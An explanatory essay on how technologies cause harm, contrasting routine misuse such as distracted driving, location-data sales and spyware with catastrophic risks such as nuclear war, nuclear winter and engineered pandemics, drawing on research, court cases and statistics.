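# Misuse or catastrophe: where the danger of a technology lies

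## Who causes the harm and how large it can be

Debates about dangerous technologies often compare two kinds of harm. A phone company that sells its customers' location data exposes each of them to anyone willing to pay, including stalkers. This harms people one at a time, courts and regulators can count the cases, and the rest of society carries on. An all-out nuclear war, which has never happened, could kill a large part of humanity within days and leave the survivors unable to rebuild. Many people who think about technology and risk argue that the second kind of harm deserves more weight, however rare it is, and many others think the first does.

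"Misuse" describes how a harm comes about and "catastrophe" describes how large it is, so one event can be both. Someone who releases an engineered virus, for example, misuses biotechnology and could cause a catastrophe. People still contrast the two because most misuse they meet in daily life is small, and the word has come to suggest small harms.

### How harm comes about

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguish three ways a technology does harm. They wrote about artificial intelligence, but the scheme fits any technology. One of their examples is a railway timetable.

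Misuse is harm that a person or company causes by using a technology in a way that law or ordinary morality condemns. The clearest cases involve malice, but harm done out of greed also counts. An accident is harm that a technology causes although nobody intended it, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Structural harm results from many actors' ordinary use or competition, with no single wrongdoer and no malfunction. On one prominent reading of July 1914, the European railways caused structural harm even though the trains ran as designed. Their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis in which many decisions were defensive into a general war. The mechanism is clear enough, but historians still argue over how much the railways mattered.

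We can tell structural harm from other kinds by asking whether changing one person's behaviour would remove the danger. Stopping a malicious user prevents misuse, and giving an engineer more time and care may prevent an accident. If the risk would have stayed about the same whoever had been in their position, the cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set the snow moving.

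Who or what caused a harm also depends on how far back one looks. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was an accident, but market pressure and career worries contributed to it. People who look only at the crash itself will tend to propose remedies such as better software or a penalty for the culprit, and will miss remedies for the earlier causes.

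Negligence does not clearly fit the scheme. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between accident and misuse. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that "accident" need not excuse anybody, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. That seems right, and it is the better usage. "Accident" then means only that nobody intended the harm, and leaves open who is responsible.

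The cause of a harm and its scale are separate, so the table below classifies harm by both. Routine harm here means harm that occurs often, in separate events that each affect few people, and can be counted from records. A global catastrophe is an event that does serious damage to humanity worldwide.

| | Routine harm | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | A phone company sells its customers' location data | An armed group releases an engineered pathogen |
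| **Accident** | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | The same pathogen escapes from a laboratory and spreads worldwide |
| **Structural harm** | Competing firms replace workers with software, one workplace at a time | New sensors expose hidden missiles, and a frightened state strikes first |

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If better data processing allowed one state to track another's submarines and mobile launchers, the second state would have a reason to fire before it lost them, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the resulting war might not involve any AI system, even though AI had made it more likely.

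Other classifications divide the causes differently but also keep them separate from scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause and, separately, by severity. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent as an intentional human act with a direct path to mass death, which matches its place in the table. The table's cells do overlap, however. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category, and many real events, such as a regional power failure, fall between the two columns.

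Everything in the left column has happened or is happening, and can be counted. The cases in the right column are scenarios, and much of the disagreement about how to weigh them starts from this difference in evidence.

### Whether a tool can be dangerous in itself

The word "misuse" also implies that a technology has proper uses and that the danger lies in people who depart from them. The American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, do the killing is the popular version of this view. *On Guns and other Devices*, an essay on the philosophy of technology, counters that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly, whatever any particular owner intends.

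Most philosophers of technology reject the view that technology is value-neutral. Joseph Pitt is the exception who has defended it at length, and Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs his argument in two premises. The first is that if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, we should be able to find those values by examining the artefacts. The second is that we cannot find them. Pitt concludes that either the values are not there or the claim that they are is trivial. He takes a value to be someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action, and such an endorsement is hard to locate in a physical object. He asks where the value is supposed to be in the blueprint of a bridge. The blueprint has numbers for the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no reason why either should be a moral fact.

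He chose a bridge because of Langdon Winner, who in 1980 gave the debate its most famous example. Winner argued that the planner Robert Moses built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways unusually low so that buses could not pass under them, which kept Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. On this account, the bridges kept excluding people without anyone having to decide on it again. Winner also distinguished features of a whole type of technology from features of a particular instance. These bridges might be political in a way that bridges in general are not.

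Historians have disputed the story about Moses, but Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, explains why this weakens the case against neutrality less than it seems to. Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a single possible counterexample refutes him. It is enough that someone could build such a bridge for such a reason. Nor do critics of neutrality need to claim that every tool embodies values. They can accept that Noam Chomsky's hammer is neutral, since it serves equally well to build a house or to crush a skull.

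Miller proposes a test for telling the cases apart. An artefact embodies a value if its function is laden with that value, it needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. He has in mind things like city benches with high bars between the seats, which prevent homeless people from lying down. Heyndels faults some of Miller's reasoning but reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that nobody can properly describe an artefact as an artefact in purely physical terms, because it has a function, which people can discover by ordinary observation. He adds that harmful functions can make an artefact value-laden even if nobody intended them.

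Applied to the two examples at the start, Miller's test gives different answers. A mobile network has to know roughly where a phone is in order to deliver a call to it, so the phone's traceability has an innocent justification, and the test gives no ground for saying that phones embody surveillance. The data sale looks like misuse in the full sense. A thermonuclear warhead has features that make no sense except for destruction on the scale of a city. (A believer in deterrence would reply that the value it embodies is security. That is a dispute about which value is in the object, and Pitt has already lost it.)

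But none of this settles how much either technology should worry anyone, because neutrality is a thesis about moral value, and the size of the possible harm depends on physics, biology and numbers. Even if Pitt is right about everything, and the hammer and the warhead are equally neutral, one person with bad intentions can kill vastly more people with the warhead. Whether technology is neutral matters more for choosing remedies. Rules about conduct should be enough if the danger lies wholly in conduct, but if it lies partly in what people build and how widely they distribute it, somebody also has to decide what to build.

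### What counts as a catastrophe

Definitions of a global catastrophe vary widely. A survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025 gave more than 1 million deaths, or more than 100 billion dollars in financial loss, as examples of a catastrophic outcome. Chin speaks of several million deaths, or of severe disruption to the global order. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a cost-benefit study by Shulman and Thornley, counts only events that kill at least 5 billion people. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population, but they count everyone affected, not only the dead, so they include the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people.

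A war that killed 100 million people would exceed the survey's threshold a hundred times over but would not meet Shulman and Thornley's. A market crash could meet the financial criterion without killing anyone. The threshold is much lower still for "major" risks than for "catastrophic" ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on a survey from 2026, covers events that cause at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage, and one airliner crash could cause that many deaths. Readers therefore need to know the threshold to interpret a probability of "catastrophe".

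An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) shows why the second half of that definition is needed by starting from extinction alone and revising the definition each time it fails.

The extinction people fear is premature extinction, since the universe will eventually become uninhabitable and humanity will die out in any case. Nothing terrible would have happened if our descendants evolved into another species, equally intelligent and equally capable of a good life, or if they left Earth and flourished elsewhere. The fear is therefore better described as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. But some events that humanity survives might cause a loss of similar size. A nuclear war might leave a small population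 at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever to follow, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Greaves therefore uses extinction as a yardstick and counts any event that is about as bad, or worse, as a catastrophe.

The definition of an existential catastrophe also depends on when the loss is measured. If only the actual outcome counts, nobody living just after a totalitarian takeover could be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might yet fall. Helping a stranger across the road could also turn out to be one, if the delay changed who was born and this led to a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves does not think these results rule out that definition, but she leans towards one based on expected value, under which the loss is roughly how far the event lowers the value that one could reasonably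 expect the future to hold. She argues that lost "potential", properly understood, means the same thing.

So size alone does not make a catastrophe existential. A war that killed 5 billion people would be a global catastrophe under every threshold above, but whether it was existential would depend on what the remaining 3 billion or so could rebuild. Greaves also notes that some philosophers doubt that premature extinction would be so very bad, and they would need a different measure.

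### The claim in dispute

Expected deaths are the probability of each outcome multiplied by the deaths in that outcome, summed over all outcomes. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that kills 5 billion people therefore means 5 million expected deaths a year, even though in nearly every year nobody dies of it.

The argument for putting the worst outcome first is that a technology's danger depends mainly on the largest disaster it makes possible, provided that the disaster's probability is not negligible, because even a small probability of billions of deaths can outweigh the technology's everyday effects. People can also learn from routine harm and reduce it through lawsuits, legislation and redesign, but, as Grey and Segerie stress, they cannot try again after an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley contend that standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already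 use, justifies much more spending on prevention, even without special concern for the distant future.

The opposing view is that known harm should come first. Its victims exist, records show roughly how many there are, and some of the remedies have worked before. There is no comparable evidence for the probability of an unprecedented disaster, so multiplying that probability by 5 billion still produces a guess. Without some limit on this calculation, any hypothetical disaster could outrank any real injury if it were terrible enough. On this view, attention to hypothetical disasters takes attention away from people who have already been harmed.

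The debate is older than AI, but AI made it public. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement compares these risks only in scale. A pandemic can start in a market or a laboratory, and a nuclear war can start with a decision or a false alarm, but the statement does not specify how AI would cause harm. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

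Many readers found it strange that the people warning of extinction were also building the systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published the same day, asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had tried to preempt a different complaint, that talk of extinction would draw attention away from the harm AI was already doing. In the press release, he named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks, and asked industry and governments to address these along with the threat to human existence.

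## How misuse of mobile phones does harm, and what keeps it limited

The best-documented harm from mobile phones is road crashes. In 2024, US crashes in which a driver was using a phone killed 437 people and injured about 32,000, according to *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026), a statistical note from the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA. Nobody intends such a crash, but law and ordinary morality condemn texting while driving, so these crashes count as misuse as well as accidents.

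### Drivers who use their phones

Distraction of every kind, including eating, adjusting the radio and talking to passengers, killed 3,208 people that year and injured about 315,000. All US road crashes killed 39,254. On these figures, phones account for about one road death in ninety.

The true number is almost certainly higher. The counts come from reports that police write after the crash, and a driver who was texting has good reason not to mention it. The report forms also vary. Some have a field for distraction, while on others the officer can record it only in the narrative, and NHTSA warns that some states may report too few cases and others too many.

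Instead of relying on police reports, researchers can run a naturalistic study, in which they record ordinary drivers on ordinary trips to see what they were doing just before a crash. Blincoe and colleagues used a study of this kind to estimate for the agency that distraction played a part in 29 per cent of all crashes in 2019, and that these crashes killed 10,546 people. That is more than three times the number of deaths attributed to distraction in police reports in a typical recent year.

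The 10,546 deaths cover all distraction, not only phones. For phones alone, NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* (2026) gives a figure of 6 per cent of all crashes, citing the same research. If phones also caused 6 per cent of road deaths, that would be about 2,400 deaths in 2024. This is probably too high, because distraction seems to matter less in fatal crashes. Police recorded it in 12 per cent of all crashes in 2024 but in only 8 per cent of fatal ones. Phone use probably causes between several hundred and about 2,000 deaths a year on American roads, and present records don't allow a much narrower estimate.

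### Companies that sell data or break into phones

The sale of location data needed no crash or malfunction. Each of the four largest US carriers sold access to its customers' locations to "aggregators", which resold it to companies offering location-based services such as roadside assistance. The law requires a carrier to get a customer's express consent first. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2024), found that the carriers tried to pass this duty down the chain of buyers and that in many cases nobody obtained valid consent.

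The trade in phone location data came to light in 2018. Securus, which provides phone services to prisons, also ran a location-finding service, and a Missouri sheriff had used it to track many people without their consent or any legal authority. After the carriers learned of this, they kept selling access without reasonable safeguards. The carriers dispute the blame. In The Record's *Supreme Court rules FCC fines punishing telecom giants for sharing location data*, AT&T complains that the regulator was punishing it for another company's breach of contract, and Verizon claims that a single bad actor had reached the data of very few customers and that Verizon then shut the programme down.

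In April 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint, by then part of T-Mobile, $12 million. The carriers paid and went to court, arguing that the Constitution entitled them to a jury. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1, but its reasoning weakened the fines. As the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains, the Court held that the agency needs no jury because its orders are not binding. A company can decline to pay, and owes nothing unless the Justice Department sues and wins a jury trial.

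The carriers now want refunds, arguing that they paid only because they thought they had to. The Supreme Court refused in August to rehear Verizon's case, as Betz reported in *Supreme Court rejects Verizon effort to get $46.9M FCC fine refund* (2026). AT&T can still seek a refund in the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that originally sided with it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon, T-Mobile Want Refunds on Location Data Fines* (2026). T-Mobile has asked the Supreme Court to send its case back to the appeals court that heard it. In late September, Neenan reported in *FCC to Supreme Court* (2026) that the FCC had urged the justices to refuse.

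Commercial spyware affects fewer people but invades their privacy much more. The Israeli company NSO Group sells governments a program called Pegasus, which can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone and camera. In 2019 it got into phones through a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature, even if the target didn't answer the call. WhatsApp identified about 1,400 targets, including journalists and human-rights activists, and sued NSO. A California jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. The judge cut this to about $4 million that October, but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users again.

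WhatsApp fixed the flaw for everyone at once, which closed that route into the phones. Until then, every phone with the vulnerable version was open to the same attack. The number of victims stayed low mainly because NSO's customers picked their targets one by one.

### Designs said to be addictive

The largest dispute about phones is about the effects of using them as intended. Thousands of American lawsuits allege that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap designed their apps to keep children hooked, through features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which remove natural stopping points. The companies deny this, and also deny that their products have contributed to depression and anxiety among young people.

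*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) provides some of the best evidence for the companies' side. It used three surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Results from such surveys can depend on researchers' choices, such as which questions measure well-being and which background factors to adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis across thousands of defensible combinations. Teenagers who used more digital technology did report lower well-being, but the association was weaker than the one for wearing glasses, and technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

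Correlations like these cannot show what causes what. Critics, including the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, also object that the analysis averages across television, games and phones, and across boys and girls. They argue that this hides a stronger link between social media and depression in girls.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, come closer to isolating a cause. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting. Access worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect that earlier research attributes to losing a job. The design is strong, but the subjects were college students rather than younger teenagers, and they mostly used Facebook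 on a computer, so the effects of today's apps could be worse or better.

These results conflict less than the public argument suggests, since both describe a small average effect. A small average can still matter when it applies to many people. Suppose that mental health follows a bell curve, that the worst-off tenth of teenagers need treatment, and that social media shifts the whole curve by 0.085 standard deviations. The share who need treatment then rises from 10 per cent to about 11.6 per cent. Among 20 million teenagers, that is more than 300,000 additional people, and no doctor could tell which of them would have been well otherwise. (The calculation assumes that everybody shifts equally, which is unlikely.)

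In March 2026, in the first of the lawsuits over social media's harm to an individual to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman 6 million dollars (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, when first Meta and then Snap settled with the remaining plaintiffs. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported the last of these deals.

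The states have won far larger sums. In August Meta settled with nearly all of them and agreed to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* puts the settlements at up to 18 billion dollars over ten years, of which 5 billion depends on similar deals with Meta's competitors. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives a figure of 17.1 billion. New Mexico did not join the settlement and went to trial twice. It won 942 million dollars over harms to children, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026), and in October a judge ordered Meta to pay 25 billion for misleading users in the state about their data. Meta says it will appeal both.

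These legal outcomes do not settle the scientific question. The $6 million verdict depends on one woman's history, a settlement does not establish facts, and the largest penalty was not about mental health.

### Why the yearly total is stable

Road deaths can be counted individually, unlike the effects on mental health, and the count barely changes from year to year. This is because millions of drivers handle a phone at some point, each has a tiny chance of killing someone, and one driver's crash has almost no effect on whether another driver crashes.

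Counts of this kind follow a Poisson distribution. If *n* drivers each have a small chance *p* of causing a death, and the cases are independent, the expected count is *np*, written λ. The variance is *np*(1 − *p*), which is almost equal to λ when *p* is tiny. The probability of exactly *k* deaths is then λ^*k* e^(−λ) / *k*!, and the standard deviation, the typical distance of a year's count from the average, is the square root of λ. For an average of 437, the standard deviation is about 21, or 5 per cent of the average, and this percentage falls as the average rises.

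The last two rows of the table test this prediction against NHTSA's counts, comparing the variation that chance alone would produce with the variation that occurred.

| | Deaths in crashes involving phone use | All US road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 397 | 39,007 |
| 2021 | 423 | 43,230 |
| 2022 | 406 | 42,721 |
| 2023 | 406 | 41,025 |
| 2024 | 437 | 39,254 |
| Average | 414 | 41,047 |
| Standard deviation expected from chance | 20 | 203 |
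| Actual standard deviation | 16 | 1,933 |

The phone deaths fit the prediction well. Some crashes kill more than one person, but this makes little difference, since the 437 deaths in 2024 came from 404 crashes. If the average stays at 414 and the crashes stay independent, the chance of a year with 600 or more deaths is less than one in a million billion.

Total road deaths vary more than nine times as much as they would by chance, so something must have raised or lowered the risk for many drivers at once, perhaps changes in how much and how fast people drove during and after the pandemic. Phone deaths may well respond to the same influences. But five per cent of 414 is only about 20 deaths, and chance alone produces that much variation, so five years of data cannot show whether the crashes are independent. The data do show that even an influence shared by the whole country changed the total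 by a few thousand deaths, far less than a tenfold increase.

Behaviour can change even when the count is stable. The National Safety Council's *Distracted Driving* reports that between 2015 and 2024 the share of drivers whom roadside observers saw holding a phone to their ear fell from 3.8 to 1.9 per cent, while the share typing on or otherwise handling a device rose from 2.2 to 4.5 per cent. Much of that rise came in 2024, yet recorded phone deaths increased by only 31 that year, which could be chance. The extra handling may have happened mostly at red lights, where the observers stand, or police reports may not reflect the change.

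### What else limits the harm

Independence keeps one bad event from turning into thousands, but reducing the number of bad events takes people who notice the harm, find its cause and change something. With phones, they have plenty of opportunity to do this. A crash has identifiable victims, and investigators can examine the wreck and the phone records. Because harm recurs, researchers can compare many cases, as Braghieri and colleagues did with the colleges. Manufacturers can then change the product, and legislators can change the rules, for example by banning phone use at the wheel. In 2016 Samsung withdrew the entire Galaxy Note 7 model after its batteries caught fire. Because society survives each mistake, engineers can try another remedy when one does not work.

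This process works much better for some harms than for others. Most people whose location a carrier sold never learned of it, so they could not complain. A teenager with depression cannot know whether an app caused it. Correction can also be slow. The abuse of location data became public in 2018, the regulator proposed fines in 2020 and imposed them in 2024, and the carriers were still fighting over refunds in the autumn of 2026.

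### Whether phones have a catastrophic worst case

Crash statistics cannot rule out a catastrophe caused by phones, because they describe harm that happens to drivers separately. A catastrophe would need a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a part, a flaw or an exposure. People who contrast phones with nuclear weapons usually assume that phones could not cause a catastrophe.

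Radiation from phones was once a serious concern. Phones exposed billions of people to radio waves within about two decades, and some cancers take longer than that to appear, so a danger might not have become visible until most of humanity had been exposed. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed this radiation as possibly carcinogenic. Radio waves carry far too little energy to break chemical bonds in DNA, which is some reassurance, but that does not rule out every other way they might cause cancer.

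In a later review commissioned by the WHO, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk in the general and working population*, Karipidis and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 63 studies and found no increase in brain cancer. For glioma, the most common malignant brain tumour, people who used mobile phones had 1.01 times the risk of people who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13). The risk also did not rise among people who had used phones for ten years or more. The reviewers rated their certainty as moderate because the studies were observational and many relied on people's memory of their phone use.

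The upper end of that interval also limits how much harm phones could be doing. Brain and nervous-system cancers kill roughly 250,000 people a year worldwide, so a 13 per cent rise in all of them would mean about 30,000 more deaths a year. That would be a grave harm, and far more deaths than phones cause on American roads. But it would take three decades to reach a million deaths, the lowest death threshold given earlier for a catastrophe, and people would have time to respond.

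An attacker can also cause a common-mode failure deliberately. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at almost the same moment. Handheld radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Israel, which later acknowledged the operation, had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah received them.

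The attack shows that consumer electronics can harm many users at once, but it would be very hard to repeat on a global scale. An ordinary phone battery can burn, but it does not detonate like the explosive in the pagers, so an attacker would have to add explosives to each device. Israel did this for a few thousand devices intended for a single buyer. Doing it to a billion phones would require the cooperation of several competing manufacturers, and a customs officer or repair shop that opened one phone could expose the plot.

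Software does not have this limit, because one update can reach every device of a type within hours. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most of the world's smartphones run one of two operating systems, so a similar fault or a deliberate attack could disable a large share of them. Some people would die because they could not call an ambulance. The number of deaths would depend on how long the outage lasted and whether landlines and radios still worked, but it seems very unlikely to approach the millions.

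One of the surveys described earlier, however, counted financial losses of more than 100 billion dollars as catastrophic. The world economy produces about 300 billion dollars' worth of goods and services a day, so a one-day phone outage that cut that day's output by a third would reach the threshold.

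## How a technology becomes able to cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe

Phones that distract drivers kill people in small numbers because the harm from each crash is limited to the people involved. A technology can cause far more harm if a single use destroys a city, as with nuclear weapons; if it releases something that copies itself, as with engineered pathogens; or if traces of billions of ordinary uses build up somewhere that everyone depends on, as the refrigerants known as CFCs did in the atmosphere.

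### Nuclear war

The Hiroshima bomb had the power of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT and killed roughly 100,000 people. The nuclear states now hold about 12,000 warheads, many of them several times as powerful, so a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions through blast, burns and radiation. Estimates in the billions depend on how much sunlight the smoke from fires would block and how far harvests would fall as a result.

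The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, describes how fires from a nuclear explosion can put soot into the stratosphere. The flash of heat can set fire to things kilometres away, and the blast wave then wrecks buildings and starts more fires. If there is enough to burn and the weather allows it, separate fires merge into a firestorm, whose heat drives a column of smoke upwards. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove soot within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. Because soot is dark, it absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose in this way, although it contained less than a hundredth of the soot in even the smallest scenario below.

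Blocking sunlight cools the surface and reduces rainfall. The climate scientist Joshua Coupe, who simulated a war on the scale of the American and Russian arsenals, told the magazine Eos that sunlight at the surface would fall by about 75 per cent within the first couple of years. Rainfall would drop by about 58 per cent, and temperatures would fall to nearly 10°C below normal.

In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues published estimates of how six different amounts of soot would affect food supplies. They fed a climate model's output into models of crops and fisheries, then worked out how many people each country could feed after its food stores ran out. The table gives three of their cases.

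| | India–Pakistan war, smallest case | India–Pakistan war, largest case | US–Russia war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100 of 15 kilotons | 500 of 100 kilotons | 4,400 of 100 kilotons |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 5 million tonnes | 47 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
| Direct deaths | 27 million | 164 million | 360 million |
| Fall in calories from the main crops | 7% | up to 50% | about 90% |
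| People without food at the end of year two | 255 million | 2.5 billion | 5.3 billion |

In the largest case, hunger threatens about fifteen times as many people as the bombs kill, most of them in countries that nobody attacked.

These totals depend heavily on how people respond. Xia's team assumed that international food trade stops, that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country keeps as many people alive as it can while the rest starve. In their model, stopping trade would leave about 5 per cent of humanity, some 350 million people, without food even without a war. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest case, where people eat some of the livestock grain, so stopping trade matters more in that case than the cooling does. If countries shared food evenly, gave people all the livestock grain and eliminated household waste, there would be enough food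 for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

Sharing food could not prevent famine after the largest war modelled, because the world's food supply falls by about 77 per cent. That leaves some 650 kilocalories per person per day, a third of what people need. The model omits shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make the famine worse, and cold-tolerant crops and foods that grow without much light, which could make it less severe.

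### The dispute over nuclear winter

Reisner and colleagues dispute the middle of this chain in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They work mainly at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. They simulated a war like the smallest one in the table. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot into their climate model at a height of roughly 9 to 13 kilometres, the climate changed about as much as in earlier studies. But when they also simulated the fires, these produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. The resulting effects on global temperature were much smaller than in earlier work, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

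The two camps agree fairly well about what soot does once it is high enough in the atmosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares them, traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated the wrong fire. They said it had too little fuel, closer to a suburb's than a city centre's, and winds too strong for a firestorm. The simulation also left out the heat that condensing water adds to a rising plume and covered only 40 minutes. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner's team tried a range of fuel loads, defended the wind speed and the duration, and agreed that the effect of condensation needs more research. They conceded that their fire was not a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely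 in Indian and Pakistani cities, where concrete buildings dominate.

The effect on climate therefore depends heavily on how much of a city would burn. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, simulated fires with different amounts of fuel. The soot had no effect on average global climate when 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre. At 160 kilograms, with a hundred fires burning at once like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the surface cooled for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations.

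Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university and civilian scientists have generally found severe effects, while weapons-laboratory scientists have generally doubted them. He suspects that institutional interest partly explains the split. If smoke from the enemy's burning cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests, even a successful first strike would be "self-assured destruction", and a nuclear posture based on the ability to strike first would make little sense. His suspicion is reasonable, but it cannot settle how high soot rises, and scientists who favour disarmament also have a stake in the answer. The Livermore result does not clearly support either side.

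Reisner's findings also concern a hundred small bombs in two countries, so they are only limited reassurance about thousands of larger ones. On the other hand, 4,400 warheads may be too many to assume. The National Academies committee thought that a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it, and the committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. If the amount of soot decreased in proportion, 2,000 warheads would still produce nearly 70 million tonnes, more than in the case that leaves 2.5 billion people without food.

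The committee did not say which camp is right. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how societies would respond. Brian Toon, who helped to develop the nuclear-winter theory in the 1980s, complains in the abstract for his lecture *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (CISAC, 2026) that there are no measurements of smoke from burning buildings and that no federal agency has a research programme. Some newer studies do not model the disputed step. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, for example, starts with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere and finds that a war on the Ukraine–Russia border would cool the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year. A United Nations panel was still working on its reassessment when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* came out in November 2026, and should report in 2027.

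The direct deaths from a large nuclear war would be enough to meet most of the definitions of a global catastrophe given earlier. The war could reach Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths only by causing famine, and it is plausible but unproven that the famine would kill that many people.

The surest time to stop this chain of events is before the first launch. Leaders can refuse to fire, as some officers did during past false alarms, and treaties can reduce the number of warheads. States can also aim away from cities, which hold most of the fuel for fires. Once cities are burning, nobody has a practical way to remove the soot from the stratosphere. The remaining options are larger food stores, open trade, and giving grain to people before animals, all of which require working governments and ports. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear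 War* warns that even a limited exchange could bring down water, power and financial systems far from any explosion, at the time governments most need them.

### Engineered pathogens

An attacker needs another bomb for each new city, but a contagious pathogen multiplies in the people it infects. If each case infects three others, one case leads to 3 new cases in the first generation, 9 in the second and 27 in the third. If a generation takes five days, the tenth would have 59,049 new cases after fifty days, and the twentieth would have about 3.5 billion.

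Real epidemics slow down before that, because the pathogen has fewer people left to infect. If two-thirds of the population are immune, each case infects one person on average instead of three, and the epidemic stops growing. Vaccines can create this immunity safely. Isolation and distancing also reduce infections, and if they prevent more than two-thirds of them, each generation of cases is smaller than the last.

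The size of an outbreak depends greatly on when health authorities act. Suppose they cut the average number of people each case infects from 3 to 0.9. Each existing case then leads to nine more in total before the outbreak dies out (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ...). If they act at the fifth generation, when there are 243 new cases, about 2,200 more people fall ill. If they act at the tenth, about 530,000 do.

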